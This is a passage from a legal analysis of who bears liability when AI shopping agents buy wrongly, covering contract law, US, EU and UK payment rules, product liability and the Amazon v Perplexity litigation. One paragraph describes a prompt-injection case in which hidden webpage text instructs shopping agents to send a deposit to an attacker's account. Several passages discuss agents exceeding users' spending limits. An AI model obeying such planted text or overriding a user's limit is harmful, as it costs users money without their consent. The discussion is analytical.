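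It is unclear how far the judgment applies to today's agents. B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court could infer the programmer's intentions from the trades. Nobody programmed the shop's sales agent to sell Maya a dishwasher for 1,100 euros, and it might answer the next customer differently.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. That approach suits a language model better, because it works even if no one foresaw the deal. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on whose state of mind counts, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put to use. For a sales agent, that would presumably include the shop's instructions to it.

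### If the shop's agent could read the limit

Now suppose Maya's agent sent the order with a payment mandate that showed a limit of 600 euros. The shop's agent could read the mandate before confirming the sale at 1,100 euros, but no employee read it.

Under the agency analogy, Maya is not bound by her agent's 1,100-euro purchase if the shop's AI sales agent has seen her mandate, which sets a limit of 600 euros. A company generally cannot deny knowing what a human sales assistant learned on the job, and the same reasoning would extend to its sales agent. The shop therefore cannot reasonably believe that Maya's agent may spend 1,100 euros.

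Under the tool theory, the order is still hers, so she has to rely on the law of mistake. The mandate helps her because, under UETA, a message can count as received even if no human is aware of it. An American court could well find that the shop had reason to know something was wrong.

Her task is harder under *Quoine*, because she would have to find someone who set up the shop's agent and knew, or had reason to know, that it would exploit buyers' mistakes. If the shop had told the agent to ignore mandates, she would have a good case. But if it had bought the agent ready-made and never thought about mandates, she might lose because the shop had been careless, which seems a poor result. UNCITRAL's Article 8 deals with this better because it also covers what the shop should have known.

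| Rule | The shop did not know the limit | The shop's agent could read the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool theory, including UETA | Bound | Bound unless the law of mistake releases her; good prospects in the United States |
| Agency law by analogy | Probably bound, through apparent authority | Not bound |
| UNCITRAL's Article 7 alone | Bound, subject to agency law and the law of mistake | The same, but with a stronger case for mistake |
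| UNCITRAL's Articles 7 and 8 | Bound | Probably not bound |
| *Quoine* | Bound | Depends on what the people behind the shop's agent knew and intended |

If Maya's agent had mentioned 600 euros early in a long chat, the shop could fairly object that it received two conflicting messages and that customers often change their minds about a budget. That objection is much weaker when a signed limit arrives with the order. The agent has good reason to hold the limit back until then, because revealing it earlier would let the shop see how much it could charge.

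### When the business's agent makes the mistake

Businesses have also tried to avoid responsibility for their agents. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

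The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not concern a contract that a chatbot had made. Still, a shop that blamed its sales agent for a false promise would probably lose too.

Moffatt's case could have been harder to prove if he had used an agent too. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another. A personal agent can read the whole website in seconds, and may have seen the correct policy before it accepted the chatbot's version. The business could then argue that the user knew the correct policy through her agent.

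The rules on contracts also apply to both sides. If the shop's agent mistakenly sold Maya the 1,100-euro dishwasher for 590, the shop would be bound on the same principles as she is. Article 8 would let the shop out of the sale if it could not reasonably have expected it and Maya, or perhaps her agent, should have realised this. A rule that makes it easier for users to get out of bad deals may therefore also let businesses get out of deals that are good for users.

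### Whether acting for business matters

Whether Maya is bound would change little if she were buying the dishwasher for her translation studio. UETA, E-SIGN and UNCITRAL's Article 7 apply to both consumers and businesses. UETA gives the right to undo a typing error to an "individual" rather than a consumer, so Maya would not lose that right merely because she was ordering for the studio.

A business purpose may, however, affect the evidence of an agent's authority. If the studio's agent had placed several orders above 1,000 euros with the same shop, and Maya had always paid, the shop would have much better grounds for believing the agent had authority. But a private customer who had regularly paid for similar purchases would create much the same appearance of authority. Businesses also often trade under a framework agreement that settles in advance who bears the risk of errors, and such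 an agreement takes precedence over UNCITRAL's Article 8.

The European Law Institute's rules are the exception because they protect only consumers. If the dishwasher were solely for the studio, Maya could not rely on Article 22. This distinction may become less important, because the Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting standard contract terms for both consumer and business deals in a project that runs until March 2027. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* acknowledges that many of the problems the Institute's consumer rules address arise equally in business deals.

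Even if using the agent for the studio made Maya its deployer under the AI Act, the shop would have the same contractual claim to its 1,100 euros.

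## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly?

The user usually bears the loss at first, because her bank will probably treat the payment as one she authorised. Payment rules protect people much better against thieves who steal their card details than against their own agents' mistakes. She may recover some of the loss from the shop by returning the goods, or from the agent's supplier if the software was at fault.

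Suppose again that Maya's agent bought the 1,100-euro dishwasher despite her 600-euro limit. If she can return it, which depends on consumer law, she may lose only the delivery cost. If she can't, she loses the 500 euros above her limit, minus whatever the better machine's extra quality is worth to her.

In this example the agent misread a clear instruction. It might instead have paid a fake shop that sent nothing. Or Maya might have asked for "a good dishwasher, not too expensive" and the agent might have spent more than she intended. Her bank usually can't tell a misread instruction from a vague one, because it sees the same 1,100-euro payment either way. That difference matters more when she claims against the supplier.

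### Bank accounts and debit cards in the United States

American payment rules are detailed enough to calculate what a user would owe, so suppose for now that Maya lives in the United States and the prices are in dollars. Regulation E protects consumers who pay by debit card or electronic bank transfer, but it limits their liability only for unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it, they lacked actual authority to do so, and the consumer received no benefit from it.

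Maya's agent had no actual authority to spend $1,100, but the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card or login, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Under an official comment, a consumer is "fully liable" for transfers by, for example, a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given.

Maya owes the $1,100 even if her agent is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. This exclusion covers only a "person", but an unauthorised transfer must also come from a "person other than the consumer". If the software is not a person, Maya probably made the payment herself, using a tool. If the supplier is the person who made the payment, the exclusion applies because she gave the supplier access. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) likewise concludes that such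 a transfer is presumed authorised, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

Her position might be better if the supplier had issued her a wallet. Regulation E treats a company as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide transfers. A consumer is not liable for an erroneous transfer initiated by a financial institution's employee. A court would have to extend this rule from employees to software. That is a big step, but the supplier would at least have chosen to handle her money.

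Maya is much better protected if a thief takes her card details. Benton (2025) works through the three tiers of liability in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Suppose hackers steal her debit card details from the supplier's systems, and she learns of it on Monday. They spend $200 on Tuesday and $700 on Thursday.

- If she tells the bank by the end of Wednesday, within two business days, she owes at most $50.
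- If she tells the bank on Friday, she owes $50 of Tuesday's spending and $450 of Thursday's, because the total cannot exceed $500. The bank must show that a report by Wednesday would have prevented Thursday's loss.
- If she ignores the bank statement that lists both payments, the hackers take another $300 seventy days after the bank sent it, and she reports everything the next day, she owes $800. The cap does not cover losses more than 60 days after the statement that an earlier report would have prevented.

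These limits don't apply when the agent itself overspends. Maya can stop further losses by telling her bank that the agent is no longer authorised. Switching the agent off in its app may not be enough, because the exclusion ends only when she notifies the bank.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cardholder owes nothing for an online order that a thief places using only the card's details, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. But a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether that person had authority.

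If a court decides that Maya's agent had apparent authority to order the dishwasher, it will probably also decide that the agent had apparent authority to charge her card. The regulation's official comments also make cardholders liable when someone they allowed to use the card exceeds that permission.

A credit card still gives Maya another way to challenge the payment. As Goodwin explains, a consumer can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. This works well against a fake shop that sends nothing, but less well for the premium dishwasher, because the shop delivered exactly what her agent ordered. She would have to argue that she never accepted the dishwasher, which is more plausible if she refused the delivery than if she used it.

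Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, though a card network's own rules may let the bank reverse the payment. Benton notes that the networks usually promise consumers zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, subject to exceptions. That promise doesn't cover a payment that counts as authorised.

| What happened to $1,100 | Bank account or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
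| The agent exceeded Maya's limit | She owes $1,100 | She owes $1,100, unless she can dispute the purchase |
| A fake shop sent nothing | She probably owes $1,100 under Regulation E | Probably nothing, if she disputes the charge in time |
| A thief used her card details online, and she reported it within two business days | At most $50 | Nothing |
| The same theft, reported later but within 60 days of the statement | At most $500 | Nothing |
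| The agent paid after she had told the bank that it was no longer authorised | Nothing | Nothing |

A fake shop may also keep her card details and use them again. Those later payments would be unauthorised under both regulations, because the shop obtained the details through fraud. Single-use card numbers, such as those Muse uses at checkout, should prevent such payments.

American Express may offer more than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. The article's advice comes from the head of an identity-verification company, who also suggests giving an agent its own bank account with a small balance. If Maya's agent had been limited to a $600 account with no overdraft, it could not have spent $1,100.

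### If the account belongs to a business

Regulation E covers only accounts that consumers set up "primarily for personal, family, or household purposes", so protection depends on the purpose of the account rather than the purpose of the purchase. Maya is protected if she uses her personal account to buy a dishwasher for her translation studio, but not if she uses the studio's account to buy one for her kitchen.

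Wire transfers and many other bank transfers from a business account instead fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The bank and the business can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a telephone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even if nobody there authorised the payment. The business can avoid this by proving that the payment came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. The studio would find this very hard to prove if an agent held its password. Article 4A does not cover debit cards, so the studio would have to rely on its contract with the bank and the card network's rules for those payments.

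Business credit cards are better protected. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* explains that the credit card liability rules apply whatever the card is for, although most of Regulation Z covers only consumer credit. A company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give up the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use, but Maya works alone. Her studio would therefore owe at most $50 if a thief used its card, but it would not have a consumer's right under Regulation Z to dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

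### The banks' new terms

Several large American banks tightened their rules on agents in autumn 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms, and that Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who should be liable. Customers had been sharing their passwords with agents anyway, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

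In November, Citi changed its terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, even if hackers take over the agent or steal the login from it. PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October, according to Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The banks say they will not reverse agents' payments, even mistaken ones. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describes another such notice.

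These terms change little for an agent's ordinary mistakes, because Regulation E already makes Maya fully liable when she has given an agent access. For hacking, they seem to go beyond what the law allows. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a bank cannot use a contract to make a consumer pay more than the regulation's limits for an unauthorised transfer, and carelessness such as writing a PIN on a card does not raise those limits. Maya gave access to the supplier, not to the hacker who stole it, which would count against any argument a bank might make that she gave the agent access voluntarily.

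The bank has a stronger argument if an attacker tricks the agent into paying without getting Maya's card or password. For example, a webpage might contain hidden text instructing shopping agents to send a deposit to a certain account. The payment would still come from software to which Maya had given access. The regulation's wording seems to make her owe $50 if a criminal steals her password from the agent, but $1,100 if the same criminal tricks it. That would be an odd result, and a court might be reluctant to follow the wording.

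A bank can see what an agent spent but may not see what the shopper authorised, a problem panellists discussed at a payments conference in November (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). If Maya asks for a refund, her bank can't tell whether she set the limit at $600 or $1,200, or whether she approved the purchase and later regretted it. If the bank refunded every such claim, it would encourage false ones.

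Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. According to Albu, banks have warned regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Citi also exempts its own agents from the new liability, Inteligencia reports, so a customer takes on less risk by using Citi's agent than a competitor's for the same task. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether such liability policies were unfair.

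A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is sensible for a clear limit of $600, because the provider has the instruction on record and can fix the fault for everyone. It is less attractive for a vague instruction, because the provider would be paying when customers change their minds.

### The same purchase in the EU and the UK

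Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 use the same test. European payment law has no rule that makes Maya fully liable merely because she gave someone access.

If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Maya may have to pay the first 50 euros, or £35 in the UK, if someone used a lost or stolen card. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. A bank could argue that she was grossly negligent if she gave an outside agent her banking password, particularly if the bank had warned her not to. The American rule is better for her because carelessness is irrelevant under it.

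For many online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient. If Maya's banking app showed "1,100 euros" and she tapped to approve it, she consented. If the bank let the payment through without this check, she owes nothing for an unauthorised payment unless she committed fraud, so the dispute would be about whether the payment was authorised. Maya would argue that she consented to 600 euros. The bank would reply that entering the card details was the agreed way to consent, and that her agent entered them. The outcome is hard to predict because the rules do not cover consent through software with a private spending limit.

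Maya might be able to get a refund even if she authorised the payment. Article 76 of the directive covers payments made through the recipient, including card payments, and allows a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The rule was probably meant for hotels and car-hire companies that charge a card after the customer has left, but an instruction to spend "up to 600 euros" does not specify an exact amount either. The shop's bank would answer that the agent confirmed exactly 1,100 euros at checkout.

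The two systems differ more on scams. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people who are deceived into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. It is unclear whether it applies when the scammer deceived only the agent, because its definition refers to deceiving a consumer. Paying with a British credit card may be safer, because section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card issuer liable alongside the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The EU directive provides no general refund for people tricked into authorising a payment. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new regulation that would add a refund for people deceived by someone posing as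 their bank, but this would not cover a payment to a fake dishwasher shop.

A contract can remove several of these protections for businesses. EU countries may choose to treat very small businesses as consumers, and the UK does so for most of these rules. In London, Maya's studio could therefore have almost as much protection as a consumer, but it could have much less in another city.

### What a payment mandate can prove

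Payment mandates are meant to give banks the missing instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses several signed records. If Maya is present at checkout, the shop signs a record of the goods and price, and she signs it too. If she is absent, she signs an instruction beforehand, such as to buy a dishwasher for at most 600 euros, and the agent uses that instruction when it finds a match. The bank and the card network receive a shorter record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

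Visa and Mastercard have built similar controls into their card systems. In Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, a registered agent receives a token, which is a substitute card number that only that agent can use. The user can set conditions on its use. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* mentions spending limits and approval controls among Visa's plans.

With these records, a bank can check that Maya's signature is genuine, that the token belongs to the agent using it, and that the amount is below her limit, if the bank receives that limit. It can't check whether the dishwasher fits under her counter, whether she understood what she signed, or whether a fake shop deceived her agent. A fraudulent sale for 590 euros would still match her mandate. A mandate therefore helps more when an agent breaks a clear numerical limit than when the instruction was vague.

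A mandate's legal effect may differ between Europe and the United States. If a European bank agreed that its customers consent to agents' payments by signing a mandate, a 1,100-euro payment under a 600-euro mandate would lack consent, and the bank would have to refund it. Under Regulation E in the United States, Maya would have to argue that the mandate served as advance notice to the bank that her agent had no authority above $600. The official comment refers to notice that someone's transfers "are no longer authorized", which suggests ending permission altogether, not limiting it. A court might or might not treat a limit as a partial refusal of permission.

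Nobody has yet shown that mandates work well in disputes. A mandate is evidence, and it doesn't settle who pays if the bank ignores it. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues warn in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that existing consumer protection laws, written for human decisions, may not handle these payments properly. Most of the agent purchases that Forter recorded did not use a commerce protocol, so most agent purchases may not carry a mandate.

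### Defective software

If neither the bank nor the shop refunds Maya, she can turn to the supplier. Her contract is usually the best basis for a claim, though any valid cap on the supplier's liability will limit how much she can recover. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover an overpriced dishwasher.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took every care, and it cannot contract out of this liability. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product is so complex that the claimant would struggle to prove one.

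But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. Its recitals exclude purely financial loss, which includes both Maya's extra 500 euros and money sent to a fake shop.

Suppose instead that her agent orders the wrong hose for the dishwasher, assures her that it fits, and the kitchen floods. She may have a claim for the ruined floor if the agent was defective. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so she couldn't claim for a desk she uses only for translating, but she could claim for a laptop she uses for both translating and watching films. This threshold is more generous than any of the consumer tests, because a little private use is enough. The wording on data is stricter and covers only data "not used for professional purposes", so the parties could dispute whether it covers a mixed folder of family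 photographs and client files.

The 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market. It does not mention software, and it covers property only if the owner used it mainly for private purposes. A cloud-based agent changes constantly, so suppliers and claimants may disagree about whether an update was substantial enough to bring an older agent under the new rules.

### Negligence

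To succeed in a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, who expect claimants to argue that developers designed agents badly, left out safeguards or failed to warn users about their limits. The lawyers add that care which seems reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles on standards. If most suppliers check the final price against the user's limit before paying, a supplier that skips this check will be hard to defend.

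The kind of loss is again the difficulty, because courts in the United States and England are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence, and German law is similar. There are exceptions, for instance where one party has assumed responsibility for another's financial affairs. A supplier that advertises an agent as a careful shopper comes closer to this than a browser maker does, but Maya would still usually do better with a contract claim.

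Her own carelessness could reduce what she recovers. If the agent had exceeded its budget twice before and she left automatic payment on, the supplier would argue that she contributed to the loss. Her claim would also be weak if her instruction was vague, unless a reasonable supplier would have made the agent ask what she meant.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. For people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. It would therefore rarely have helped someone suing Maya, though it might have helped someone suing her supplier. The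 Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants must now rely on each country's rules on fault and proof.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exemption for personal use, so it covers Maya as well as her supplier.

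California law removes the defence that an AI agent made its own decision, but it does not make anyone liable. If Maya's agent harmed someone in California, that person would still have to prove, for example, that she had been negligent. She could answer that she took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the supplier was at fault. The supplier could argue that Maya's instruction was unclear, but not that the agent made its own decision to spend $1,100.

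The table shows who probably bears the loss after any refund from the payment firm but before a claim against the supplier, except in the last row.

| Failure | User acting privately | User acting for business |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a clear instruction | The user, though an EU or UK bank might have to refund her; she has a good contract claim against the supplier | The user; the supplier can limit its liability more easily |
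| A fake shop deceives the agent | The card issuer or the shop's bank if she paid by credit card; otherwise usually the user, with a possible refund for UK bank transfers | Usually the user, with some protection for very small UK businesses |
| The user's instruction was vague | The user | The user |
| A thief steals payment details from the agent | The bank or card issuer, apart from a small sum, if she reports it promptly and was not grossly negligent under EU or UK rules | The card issuer for most US credit cards; often the user for US bank transfers |
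| A defective agent causes damage to property in the EU | The supplier | The user, if she used the property only for work; otherwise the supplier |

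## Can a shop or platform refuse a customer's agent?

A shop or platform can usually refuse a customer's agent by blocking the software, banning agents in its terms, or closing the accounts of customers who use them anyway. Hacking law has been less useful to American retailers. In a case about an agent that shops on Amazon from the customer's own computer, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that the customer, not the company that supplies the agent, accesses the site. The ruling helped that company, but it may mean that the customer is the one who broke Amazon's rules.

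### How Comet shops on Amazon

The company was Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own machine and has an optional agent called the Assistant. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains how it works, drawing on the court's opinion. If Maya asked it for a dishwasher, the process would go like this:

1. Maya's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her instructions.
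3. The servers send back the next step, such as opening a certain product page.
4. The Assistant takes that step in her browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but only Maya's browser communicates with Amazon, so the agent is hard to spot. The technical blog Educated Guesswork describes an agent that shares the user's passwords and cookies (small files that keep her signed in) as "basically the user".

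Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop its shopping agents about a year before the dispute became public. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, arguing that agents made shopping on its site worse for customers. Perplexity called this "bullying" and continued using the agents.

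Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), it accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information as a result. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

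On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought the question was close but sided with Amazon, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Two appeals judges suspended the order before it was due to take effect on 17 March (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026).

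### Who "accesses" the site

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not matter whether Amazon had withdrawn permission.

The court found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. It took much of its technical account from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others. The court then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's servers, and concluded that the user enters them with the Assistant's help. In the judges' view, Perplexity did not enter the servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

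The Assistant could not be the one accessing the site either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA uses the same words for crimes and for civil claims, so a broad reading in Amazon's lawsuit would also have broadened the crime. Customers might then have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

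California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court nevertheless rejected the California claim for the same reason, because the law still targets the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. That reasoning is less convincing here, because Perplexity's servers determine the click that sends Maya's browser to the next page, and so help to cause the page load in the ordinary sense. Maya causes it too, but more than one party can cause the same page load.

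The Assistant is clearly a tool rather than a person, but whoever uses it to enter Amazon's systems has still accessed them. It is harder to decide who that is, because both Maya and Perplexity direct the Assistant. Perplexity's lack of a direct connection to Amazon cannot settle this alone, because a criminal who takes control of a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's systems has surely accessed them. Perplexity's case differs mainly because Maya owns the laptop, has an Amazon account and asked for the visit.

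Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons. An industry group that backed Amazon later argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, and that their decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

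### Why Facebook had won a similar case

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had ruled against a company that accessed Facebook with its users' permission. Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together. Users gave it their Facebook passwords, and it sent promotional messages through their accounts. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses.

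The court held that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was therefore unauthorised. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, which can throw out a customer's friend for arriving with a shotgun even if the customer lent him the key to a safe deposit box.

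At the Perplexity hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung tried a similar comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. According to a report on Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy". If the panel had adopted his analogy, Amazon would probably have won.

The panel decided that Perplexity had not itself accessed Amazon's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, identifies this as the main difference from *Power Ventures*, in which the company itself had accessed Facebook. The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so a supplier can still be liable if it accesses a site itself after the owner has told it to stay out.

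The court expressly limited its decision to "access" under the hacking laws and to the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Wilson Sonsini lists three possible claims: interfering with Amazon's customer contracts, interfering with its computers, and bypassing technical protections for copyrighted material.

On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling depends on what those servers do, so if Amazon showed that they contacted its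 site directly, the first step of the court's reasoning would fail.

### If the agent runs in the cloud

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so if Maya sent it to buy the dishwasher, one of Meta's computers would request the page from Amazon.

Meta's position is weaker than Perplexity's. Muse's design connects Meta's own systems directly to the websites its agents visit, which Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid. Meta also stores the user's passwords, and Amazon has told it to stay away. These facts resemble those in *Power Ventures*.

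Meta could reply that the virtual machine is in effect Maya's computer. If she rented an ordinary computer in a data centre and shopped through its browser, she would be the one visiting Amazon, not the data centre's owner. American copyright law offers some support. In the *Cablevision* case, a cable company let subscribers record television programmes on its own equipment, and the court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy.

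A rented computer or a video recorder does what the customer selects, whereas Maya tells Muse what she wants to achieve and Meta's software decides where to go and what to click. A court could still find that she is the one accessing Amazon, but Meta would be unwise to count on it.

Where a browser runs makes a practical difference to Amazon, which may explain why liability would depend on it even though Maya sees much the same thing in both cases. A thief who broke into one laptop would get one person's passwords, so a company that stores millions of people's passwords is a much more attractive target. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store login details. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds this partly at odds with Meta's assurance that Muse cannot see passwords, but both statements could be true.

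How independently the agent acts could also matter. The Ninth Circuit noted that Comet's Assistant needed the user's direction and so could not work wholly independently. Muse can act with less direction. If it checked Amazon unprompted because it had decided that Maya's dishwasher was getting old, it would be harder to argue that she intentionally accessed the site.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what suppliers do to help their users, and to treat a supplier as the legally relevant actor if it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid being blocked.

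Running the agent, storing passwords and disguising where visits come from would each bring a supplier closer to that line. Goldman warns that deciding case by case would produce inconsistent results and high legal costs. Suppliers might respond by moving agents onto users' own devices, which would strengthen the suppliers' defence but let them see less of what went wrong.

### What the terms ban, and who breaks them

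If Maya is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit observed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Amazon soon did so, showing people who sent Muse to the store a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use" and reminding them that customers had agreed to those conditions.

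Some shopping agents may not violate Amazon's conditions, which have long excluded "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Maya could argue that "similar" limits the ban to robots that collect data, and that hers is buying a dishwasher. Amazon could reply that an agent must gather a lot of data about dishwashers to choose one. According to TechSpot, the terms also require third-party bots to identify themselves, which Amazon says Muse does not do. The AI Act's disclosure duty would not help Amazon enforce this requirement in Europe, because the duty does not cover order forms.

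eBay's wording leaves less room for argument. Since February 2026, its user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents" and bots based on language models unless eBay has given express permission. It also bans any automated process that "attempts to place orders without human review". Asking Maya to approve each purchase would avoid this last ban, but probably not the more general one on buying agents.

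Ticketmaster forbids people from using automated software to search for, reserve or buy tickets. In a 2017 lawsuit against ticket brokers, it relied on terms that charged 25 cents for each page requested beyond 1,000 in a day. An agent that refreshed a page every 20 seconds would request 4,320 pages in a day, which would have cost its user $830. A court might refuse to enforce such a charge against an ordinary fan, particularly if she didn't know how often her agent refreshed the page.

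| Platform | What the terms restrict | Who breaks them | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, for customers | Robots and data-gathering tools; bots that do not identify themselves | The account holder | Blocked visits, cancelled orders, a closed account |
| Amazon, for sellers | Agents that do not identify themselves, follow Amazon's policy or stop when asked | The seller | Restriction or loss of the selling account |
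| eBay, for buyers and sellers | Buying agents and other bots without eBay's permission | The account holder | Restriction, suspension or closure of the account |
| Ticketmaster | Automated searching, reserving and buying | The person using the software | Cancelled tickets; under the 2017 terms, a charge per page |

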